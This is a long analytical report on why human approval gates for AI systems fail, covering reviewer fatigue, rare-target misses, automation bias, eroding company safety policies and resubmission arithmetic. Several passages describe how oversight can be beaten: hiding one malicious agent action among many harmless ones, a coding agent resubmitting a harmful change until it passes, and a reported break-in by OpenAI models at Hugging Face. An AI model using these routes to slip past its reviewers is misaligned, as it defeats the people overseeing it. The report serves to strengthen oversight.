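Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers more careful about permission prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

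Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Careless approvals may lead to incidents that developers then know about, while knowing about incidents probably doesn't make developers careless. The data are self-reported, and the sample was not meant to represent all developers.

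### Confident reviewers and hidden errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study in which 36 people completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks missed. In another two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions had warned participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

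Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Fingerprint examiners had some idea of which of their decisions might be wrong, but these participants mostly did not. The time they spent was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed the error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

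A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the error came in the next task, but only one of 11 when they completed one task with correct code in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. Across all tasks, participants were no better at fixing hidden errors after a visible failure than before one.

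Participants sometimes improved with repetition. They fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. In between, they saw how their first solutions had turned out. Some of the improvement could come from practice and some from this feedback, which people who approve real changes often don't get.

### Why reviewers miss rare problems

People are also more likely to miss something if it rarely appears. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this with simulated airport baggage screening, in which volunteers searched images for a target object. The last column of the table is calculated from the miss rates.

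| Images with a target | Targets missed | Missed targets per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

If reviewers of AI changes behave similarly, they will miss a larger share of harmful changes as agents improve and such changes become rarer. Fewer harmful changes will get through in total, but more than a company might expect. When 1% of changes are harmful, reviewers would let through three harmful changes per 1,000 reviewed, compared with fewer than one if their miss rate stayed at 7%.

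Rarity also complicates Jarmak's proposal to test reviewers on equal numbers of each kind of case and reweight the results, because reweighting assumes that reviewers detect the same share of harmful changes in the test as they do at work. In Wolfe's experiment, a test with equal numbers would have shown a detection rate of 93%, but the rate was only 70% when targets appeared in 1% of cases.

Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which radiologists and airport security officers also missed rare targets, and notes that researchers have had great difficulty reducing the effect. (Planting extra test cases, so that problems seem less rare, is one approach.)

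Earlier research suggested that people who rarely see a target become readier to decide it is absent. They also often fail to look directly at it. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested the simpler explanation that people get bored and think about something else. Its 60 participants each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant's mind had been on the task.

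In most of their analyses, mind wandering explained most of the extra misses when targets were rare. But the researchers did not control when people's minds wandered and relied on participants' own reports. Finding a flaw in code also takes much more reasoning than spotting a T, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for code reviewers. A reviewer who has stopped thinking about the code will presumably miss flaws of any kind.

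### Deference to automated advice

Before reviewers examine a change to an AI system, they have usually seen something that can make it look safe, such as the agent's summary, a list of passed tests or an AI-written review. Psychologists call the tendency to accept such advice despite contrary evidence "automation bias".

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

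| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Reviewers may come to trust a coding agent in a similar way after months of good work, and they would then be more likely to miss its occasional errors.

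*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI. It also cites evidence that people defer more to advice that is harder to check. This could help explain why developers in Singh and colleagues' experiment accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

People do not always defer, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from the US Military Academy with members of the public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. In both groups, people ignored correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation. This is possibly because they had already committed to an answer, whereas someone reviewing an agent's pull request usually sees the agent's solution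 first.

Advice can also direct a reviewer's attention. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written code reviews. The reviews changed where the developers looked and helped them find a larger number of minor issues, but not of serious ones. The developers did not save time or feel more confident.

### When more review lets more through

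If reviewers get worse as they review more, sending them extra cases can increase the number of harmful actions they miss. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) modelled this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. An automated guard scores each action for risk and either allows it or sends it to a person. In one version of the model, the person catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

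With the best setting, the guard sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the guard sent everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. The guard no longer allowed any by itself, but the reviewer was so tired that the extra misses outweighed this gain. Turan also found that an attacker could exploit the fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones.

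Turan simulated the reviewers and assumed the fatigue curve, so the model shows only that more review can be worse, not how often it is. Early in a session, Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands, while Turan's simulated reviewer would have stopped them all. If the number of prompts caused the testers' later drop to 5%, removing harmless prompts might bring the rate back to 17%, but the testers would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands.

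## Deadlines, competition and bypassed reviews

Even attentive reviewers depend on their organisation, which decides whether they see a change, how long they have to check it and what counts as a pass. An approval gate erodes when it becomes less strict or covers less over time without anyone openly justifying the relaxation. This can happen when people skip the review, or when managers cut its time, loosen its criteria or leave the checking to whoever made the change.

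### A prompt edit at 3:15 in the morning

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The edit required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

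xAI had a review, but at least one employee could put an edit live without passing it. The company had an earlier warning, since it had blamed an unauthorised change for another incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

xAI promised three changes. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and have staff watch for bad answers around the clock. Only the added checks make the gate harder to bypass. Publication and monitoring help people notice a bad edit once it is live.

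Two months later, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the model. The update had been active for 16 hours, and xAI did not describe it as unauthorised or say whether anyone had reviewed it. If someone had, this was a false approval, which better enforcement of reviews would not have prevented.

### From six months of testing to a few days

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. One source told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

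The Financial Times, which had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, reported in April 2025 that short testing periods had become common at OpenAI. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but by 2025 they had days, sometimes less than a week. One current tester called this reckless. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

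OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This claim is plausible for tests that consist of fixed questions, but less convincing for problems that people find by exploring. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

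A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose testers have the same chance each day of discovering a particular dangerous capability, and need 60 days on average. Then

chance of finding it within *t* days = 1 − e^(−*t*/60)

Testers would find the problem 95% of the time in six months but only 11% of the time in a week. If automation made each day of testing five times as productive, they would have a 44% chance of finding it in a week. They would have to work about 26 times as fast to match six months of testing in one week.

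The model is too pessimistic if each new system differs only slightly from the last, because testers then already know where to look. GPT-4 was a large step, and its successors may have needed less than six months of testing. None of the reporting establishes that shorter testing led to the approval of a particular harmful AI model. The flattering GPT-4o update came out two weeks after the Financial Times article, but it passed because nobody had measured sycophancy. Another month of the same tests would probably not have caught the problem.

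A fixed launch date also means that a tester who needs more time has to persuade managers to postpone the launch, and may have only a suspicion to support the request. Without a fixed date, the model would not be released until the tests were finished.

### Anthropic's revisions

Companies publish revisions to their safety rules, so criteria are easier to trace than testing times. Anthropic's public log of its Responsible Scaling Policy lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Some revisions made the policy stricter. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In April 2026, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports.

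Other revisions loosened Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the security standard that came with its ASL-3 protections. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change removed all other sophisticated insiders from its scope. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

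The largest loosening came in February 2026. Under the old policy, Anthropic had committed to pause training or deployment if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite:

- Its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one.
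- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety.
- A single company might find the safeguards for the most capable models impossible to build. A RAND report had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It preferred to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The new version also introduced the regular public risk reports and required outside review of them in some circumstances. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

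*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth much. Anthropic can answer that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. It had also warned in earlier versions that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

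The critics still have a strong argument. A promise to pause is easy to keep while no rival is close, and it is useful only when pausing means falling behind. A company that withdraws the promise because of competition withdraws it in the situation it was meant for. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a better reason to change the policy, but not clearly a reason to loosen it. When Anthropic could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards.

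### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

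The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if an attacker can get the same help from another. Critics fear a race to the bottom, with each company using another's weaker safeguards to justify loosening its own. The last condition limits this, because only a company with stronger safeguards than its rival can use the clause. But if OpenAI were at 80 on some scale of protection and a rival released a model at 40, OpenAI could drop to just above 40, provided it met the other conditions. The least careful developer would then set the standard for any company with such a clause. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it has used the clause.

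In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking mass persuasion as a risk under the framework, and said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and other rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company also no longer required safety tests of models after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), unless it planned to release their weights. OpenAI's own summary of the changes did not mention this. Relaxing a requirement without announcing it is closer to erosion than relaxing it with an explanation, because critics have no stated reason to assess.

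OpenAI has since begun rewriting its safety rules again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the rewrite to a break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and to Astra nearing the "Critical" threshold. The timing is a reason for suspicion, because a company that rewrites its rules just as a model reaches the highest level can fit them to that model. But OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, and its September proposal on safety documentation for training runs also points towards stricter gates.

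### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

The best-documented case of a developer taking over the review of its own product is the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

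The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency has long delegated much of this work to the manufacturer. Some Boeing employees checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers.

MCAS could initially move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to low speeds. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had not been fully aware of these changes. Officials therefore approved the aircraft based on an outdated description, much as managers at Sony Ericsson approved projects based on old sales forecasts.

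The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

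In 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A regulator that did all the checking itself could also be lied to, so delegation was not the only cause. But delegation left the FAA with fewer people who understood the design well enough to notice the deception.

Delegating approvals does not always erode review. Congress had authorised the practice openly, partly because manufacturers have engineers and specialist knowledge that the FAA lacks, and American airlines had an excellent safety record for most of the years it was in use. Investigators examined the MAX so closely because it crashed, and nobody has looked as hard at the delegated approvals that went well. In the MAX's case, review eroded less visibly, when the FAA did not properly reconsider its decision to delegate work on a modest system after that system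 became more than four times as powerful.

AI companies already do most of their own checking without a regulator delegating it to them, so the comparable question is how independent the checkers are within the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If a company moved such assessors into the groups that build its models, the assessors would face a milder version of the pressure on Boeing's representatives.

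### Normalization of deviance

An approval process can become less strict even if no approver breaks a rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one such process "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. People see something the design does not allow, find a reason to accept it once, and then judge the next case against the one they accepted.

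Challenger's booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Under the design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings. The decisions went roughly as follows:

1. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas eroded a ring by 0.053 inches. Engineers found in tests that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so they treated the erosion as acceptable.
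2. More rings eroded on later flights. As long as the damage stayed within the tested limit, reviewers treated it as expected.
3. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that gas had blown past two of the main rings. NASA kept flying, partly because each joint had a backup ring.
4. In April 1985, gas burned through a main ring and eroded the backup too. NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight.
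5. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers.

Reviewers had asked at step 1 whether the joint worked as designed, but by step 4 they were asking whether the damage was much worse than before. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, objected to the claim that because the rings had eroded only a third of the way to failure, they had a safety factor of three. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that engineers did not understand the joint.

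Successful flights were only weak evidence for each decision. Even if every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, there would be a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row, which was the shuttle's record before Challenger's last flight. The commission also found that the engineers and managers had not properly examined the temperature records. Those records showed ring damage on only three of 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below.

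NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and punctured the left wing. The design rules did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but the accident board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable images. NASA had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank dented a booster, and managers cleared the next flight without classifying this as a serious anomaly.

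During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. According to the accident investigation board, the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when the usual standard was to prove that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal before the Challenger launch in 1986. When objectors must prove that a change is unsafe, missing evidence counts in favour of approval.

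Normalization of deviance differs from habituation. A habituated reviewer looks less closely, whereas NASA's engineers examined the O-rings after every flight and wrote detailed analyses. Normalization of deviance also differs from escalation of commitment, because someone new to the job would inherit the same lowered standard. The presidential commission put more weight than Vaughan did on schedule pressure and on managers who failed to pass on warnings. NASA accepted many other anomalies that never destroyed a shuttle, so the path to the accident looks clearer in hindsight than it was.

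Anthropic took something like an early step when most of its tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6 and it relied mainly on a staff survey to judge that the model was below its AI research threshold. It had already reported that the threshold was getting harder to rule out for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, and had responded by committing to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model. Anthropic therefore accepted weaker evidence but added a check. NASA's launch constraint could have been a similar check, but managers waived it each time.

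### Companies that held back

Competition does not steadily weaken every approval gate. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a model without being forced to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

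Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models because it found that its misuse classifiers did not meet the standard such models need. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

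These are real restrictions, and Anthropic imposed them nine months after it dropped its commitment to pause. The company still held back without that rule, but doing so is now its leaders' choice, and they could decide differently next time.

It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. He thought this estimate was slightly too low. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect a serious loss. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For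 Six Weeks*, wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and needed its computers for the next stage, which outsiders cannot easily check.

Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland is more positive and estimates that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if Anthropic keeps it up as that research becomes automated.

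*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a post in which OpenAI reported that it had paused training and testing of its strongest models while it improved their safety and security.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost.

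The sources were anonymous and may not be typical. Their doubts are also partly evidence in favour of the approval gates, since the models were still unreleased and people inside the companies were arguing about them. At NASA, engineers' doubts did not stop the launch. No one can tell whether doubts would stop a release at Anthropic or OpenAI until one of them has a profitable model ready and its staff still object.

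### Telling erosion from justified revision

If nobody may relax an approval gate, rules that turn out to be pointless will stay in place. A revision is more likely to be justified, rather than erosion of the gate, if the organisation stated its reason before a case arose that needed the revision, and if the same reason could make the gate stricter in other cases.

A reason for changing approval requirements may be an excuse if it appears only when a particular model or launch needs it. If a reason can only loosen the requirements, using it repeatedly will weaken them even if everyone is sincere. The table applies both tests to decisions described above.

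| Decision | Reason stated before the case? | Could it tighten the gate? |
|---|---|---|
| NASA accepts damaged O-rings because earlier flights survived | No | No |
| Anthropic doubles its testing interval to avoid rushed tests | No, it had just missed a deadline | Yes, it could also justify delaying a launch |
| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its security standard | Only just, eight days before Opus 4 | No, it only removes a threat |
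| OpenAI may relax its rules if a rival is careless | Yes | No, a careful rival does not oblige OpenAI to do more |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment | Before the highest levels, but after Opus 4.6 reached the "gray zone" | Ambiguous thresholds could, competition could not |

Only NASA's decision clearly fails on both questions. The insider exclusion comes close, and the others are mixed, which is a reason to examine them without assuming bad faith. A reason given late can be honest, because some faults in a rule appear only when people try to follow it. Anthropic may well have learned from its late evaluation that three months was too short. A company can also give a self-serving reason early if it sees a difficult case coming and changes the rule in time.

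A company could make its revisions easier to trust by applying a looser rule only from the next case. The model that exposed the problem with the old rule would still have to pass it, or the developer would have to record and explain an exception. Under this arrangement, Anthropic could have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but it would have had to judge Opus 4 against the earlier version, which covered most insiders.

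## Adding reviewers, limiting resubmission and testing the gate

A company that wants a more reliable gate can add reviewers, limit resubmissions, or train and test its existing reviewers. Some of these measures reduce both false approvals and false rejections, while others reduce one but increase the other.

### Averaging several reviewers' scores

A reviewer's score reflects the real merit of a change plus an error that differs from person to person. When a company averages *k* separate scores, the variance of the error falls by a factor of *k*, while the real differences between changes stay the same. If *r* is the reliability of a single score, the reliability of the mean is therefore *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*). This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which is also used in the estimate for the Coloplast employees' votes.

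For journal reviewers, a single score had an average reliability of 0.34. The mean of three such scores has a reliability of 3 × 0.34 / (1 + 2 × 0.34), or about 0.61.

| Reviewers | Reliability of their mean score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 18 | 0.90 |

The first few extra reviewers help the most. A paper at NeurIPS gets about three reviews. In a model by Arbuzov and colleagues, eight reviews would raise the chance of acceptance for a paper in the top 3–10% from 74% to 90%, but would take nearly three times as many reviewing hours. Because the conference accepts a fixed number of papers, each additional good paper it accepts would also displace a weaker one.

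But extra reviews would raise the very best papers' chance of being chosen for special attention only from 37% to 43%, because area chairs make that choice and add errors of their own. An AI company would have the same problem if ten people tested a model carefully and one executive then decided on a hunch.

Averaging across reviewers also does not remove a bias they all share. In the model by Arbuzov and colleagues, any taste that all reviewers share counts as quality, whether or not it is right.

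### Requiring everyone's approval or anyone's

At many gates, reviewers approve or reject a change instead of scoring it. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of combining such decisions. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a "polyarchy", one approval is enough. For example, an inventor turned down by one firm can try another.

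If two reviewers each approve a project with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The table shows the results for reviewers who each approve 20% of harmful changes and reject 10% of harmless ones.

| Approvals needed | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's | 20% | 10% |
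| Both of two | 4% | 19% |
| Either of two | 36% | 1% |
| All of three | 0.8% | 27% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 3% |

Requiring a second approval cuts false approvals from 20% to 4% but nearly doubles false rejections. Requiring two approvals out of three reduces both errors compared with a single reviewer, but needs a third reviewer.

Whether to require both approvals or accept either one depends on the changes that split the reviewers, as Sah and Stiglitz (1985) pointed out in an earlier version of the article. If 50 out of 1,000 changes were harmful, these two reviewers would split on 16 harmful changes and 171 harmless ones. Requiring both approvals would stop all 187, while accepting either would let them all through. So a company should require both if a false approval is more than about 11 times as bad as a false rejection.

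Requiring both approvals is also much more work when most changes are harmless. The first reviewer would approve 865 of the 1,000 changes, and the second would have to check all 865. If either approval were enough, the second would check only the 135 that the first rejected.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of any size. A simple majority is best when members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one and the average unscreened project would break even. A committee should require more than a majority when the average unscreened project would lose money and members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. A larger committee should require more votes, but not in step with its size.

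These calculations hold each reviewer's error rates fixed, which may be too optimistic. The 1985 version also shows that people who set their own standards will sensibly be more lenient in a hierarchy, because they know someone else will check. This prevents some harmless changes from being rejected, but it also reduces the protection that a second reviewer adds. If a lone approver would let through 20% of harmful changes, but each of two required approvers let through 40%, then 16% would pass both, only slightly fewer than with one approver.

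### Reviewers with the same blind spot

The 4% figure also assumes that reviewers make errors independently. Suppose instead that half of each reviewer's false approvals come from a shared blind spot, such as a problem missing from the test report. Then 10% of harmful changes get past every reviewer. Each reviewer also misses one in nine of the remaining harmful changes, for a total individual miss rate of 20%. Both reviewers miss 10% + 90% × (1/9)², or about 11%, and adding more reviewers cannot bring this below 10%.

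One reviewer who runs a new test may therefore add more than three who all read the same summary. Companies can also have reviewers record their verdicts before they discuss the change. Otherwise, like the members of the NIH grant panels, they may persuade each other of a view that another group would not share.

### Trying again after a rejection

A strict gate becomes lenient if the author of a change can resubmit it until someone approves it. If a harmful change has a 20% chance of approval on each independent attempt, the probability that it passes within *n* attempts is 1 − 0.8^*n*, which is 67% for five attempts.

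Requiring two approvals on each attempt helps less than it seems to when changes can be resubmitted. If a harmful change has a 4% chance of getting both approvals on each attempt, it has an 18% chance of passing within five attempts and about a 50% chance within 17. A coding agent could resubmit a change that many times, though few people would.

The next table shows what happens with the same reviewers when authors resubmit every rejected change. The reviewers approve 20% of harmful changes and 90% of harmless ones, and 5% of changes are harmful at the start.

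| Attempts so far | Harmful changes approved | Harmless changes approved | Harmful share of those still rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 77% |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 5 | 67% | Nearly all | Over 99.9% |

A harmful change is eight times as likely to be rejected as a harmless one (80% against 10%), so each rejection multiplies by eight the odds that the change is harmful. About 1% of the changes approved on the first attempt would be harmful, compared with 9% of those approved on the second and 43% of those approved on the third.

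A reviewer who doesn't know that a change is a resubmission will treat it as having a 5% chance of harm when the true chance is 30% or more. A company can prevent this by linking each resubmission to its earlier rejections. Sah and Stiglitz made a similar point about firms choosing projects. If one firm labels the projects it rejects, the next firm can apply a different standard to them. Without labels, a firm can protect itself only by being stricter with every project, including good ones that nobody has rejected.

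Linking also shows why a second opinion alone should not be enough. If a company requires both reviewers to approve a change because it considers split decisions too risky, it should not accept one rejection and one approval just because the approval came a week later. The author should have to provide something the first reviewer didn't have, such as a repair or a new test result. Unlike a ban on resubmission, this requirement gives harmless changes that were wrongly rejected another chance at approval.

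The 67% figure is probably too high for most gates, because attempts are rarely independent. The same reviewer may well give the same answer twice. In the blind-spot example, 10% of harmful changes pass every reviewer and the rest have a one-in-nine chance of passing on each attempt, so about 50% would pass within five attempts.

Linking a resubmission to its earlier verdict can also cause false rejections. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) had 133 novice reviewers assess machine learning papers and told some of them, chosen at random, that the paper had been rejected elsewhere. Those reviewers scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale. A lower score is reasonable if the paper is unchanged, but unfair if its faults have been fixed. A company could reduce the problem by having the new reviewer record a first impression before seeing the old verdict and the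 reasons for it.

Ethics review in the United States has no such link. In 2002 the FDA considered requiring researchers to tell a board about earlier reviews of the same study, but it dropped the idea in 2006 because it saw little sign that researchers were shopping for lenient boards. In the GAO's test with the invented surgical device, approval from one of the three boards would have been enough to start the trial.

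### Training and structured criteria

Training seems to help people find slightly more flaws for a while. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. They then sent everyone a paper with nine major errors planted in it. The trained groups found about three errors on average, and the untrained group found about two. Six months later, the benefit was no longer apparent.

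The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, compared with 76%). Rejection was correct for these papers, but the test included no sound ones, so the training could have worked partly by making reviewers stricter with every paper.

It may be easier to teach people what a score means. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, showed some professors a short video about the NIH rating scale. Those who watched it agreed more with each other and used the scale more accurately than those who didn't, and even experienced reviewers improved. But the professors scored brief descriptions, not whole applications, so the study doesn't show that the video would help them find more flaws.

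Structured criteria have worked well in job interviews. Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995) combined 111 estimates of agreement between interviewers and found that interviewers agreed more when they all asked the same questions and scored the answers in the same way. Having several ratings helped when a fixed formula combined them, but there was no evidence that it helped when a person used judgement instead.

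A template alone may change little. English ethics committees use one that lists ten topics to consider, including consent, risk and the choice of participants. Trace and Kolstoe found that the minutes often put comments under the wrong heading. Some minutes recorded no issues under a topic but then listed an issue with it among the reasons for the decision. Despite the template, the committees mostly raised different points. They might have differed even more without it, but there was no group without a template to compare them with.

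### Planted test cases

Airport security software can insert an image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag and tell the screener straight away whether they caught it. This measures how many threats screeners miss and makes threats seem less rare.

Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. Short retraining sessions with many targets and full feedback did work, and kept people alert when targets became rare again. The retraining makes people more willing to report a target but no better at telling images with targets from those without, so fewer missed targets will usually mean more false alarms.

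An AI company could test its reviewers by planting harmful changes, such as a prompt edit that removes a safety instruction or code with a hidden flaw, and blocking them from going live even if a reviewer approves them. Reviewers would have to catch 59 planted changes in a row to show with 95% confidence that they stop at least 95% of harmful ones. The company should also check how reviewers treat harmless changes, since they could pass the test by rejecting everything suspicious.

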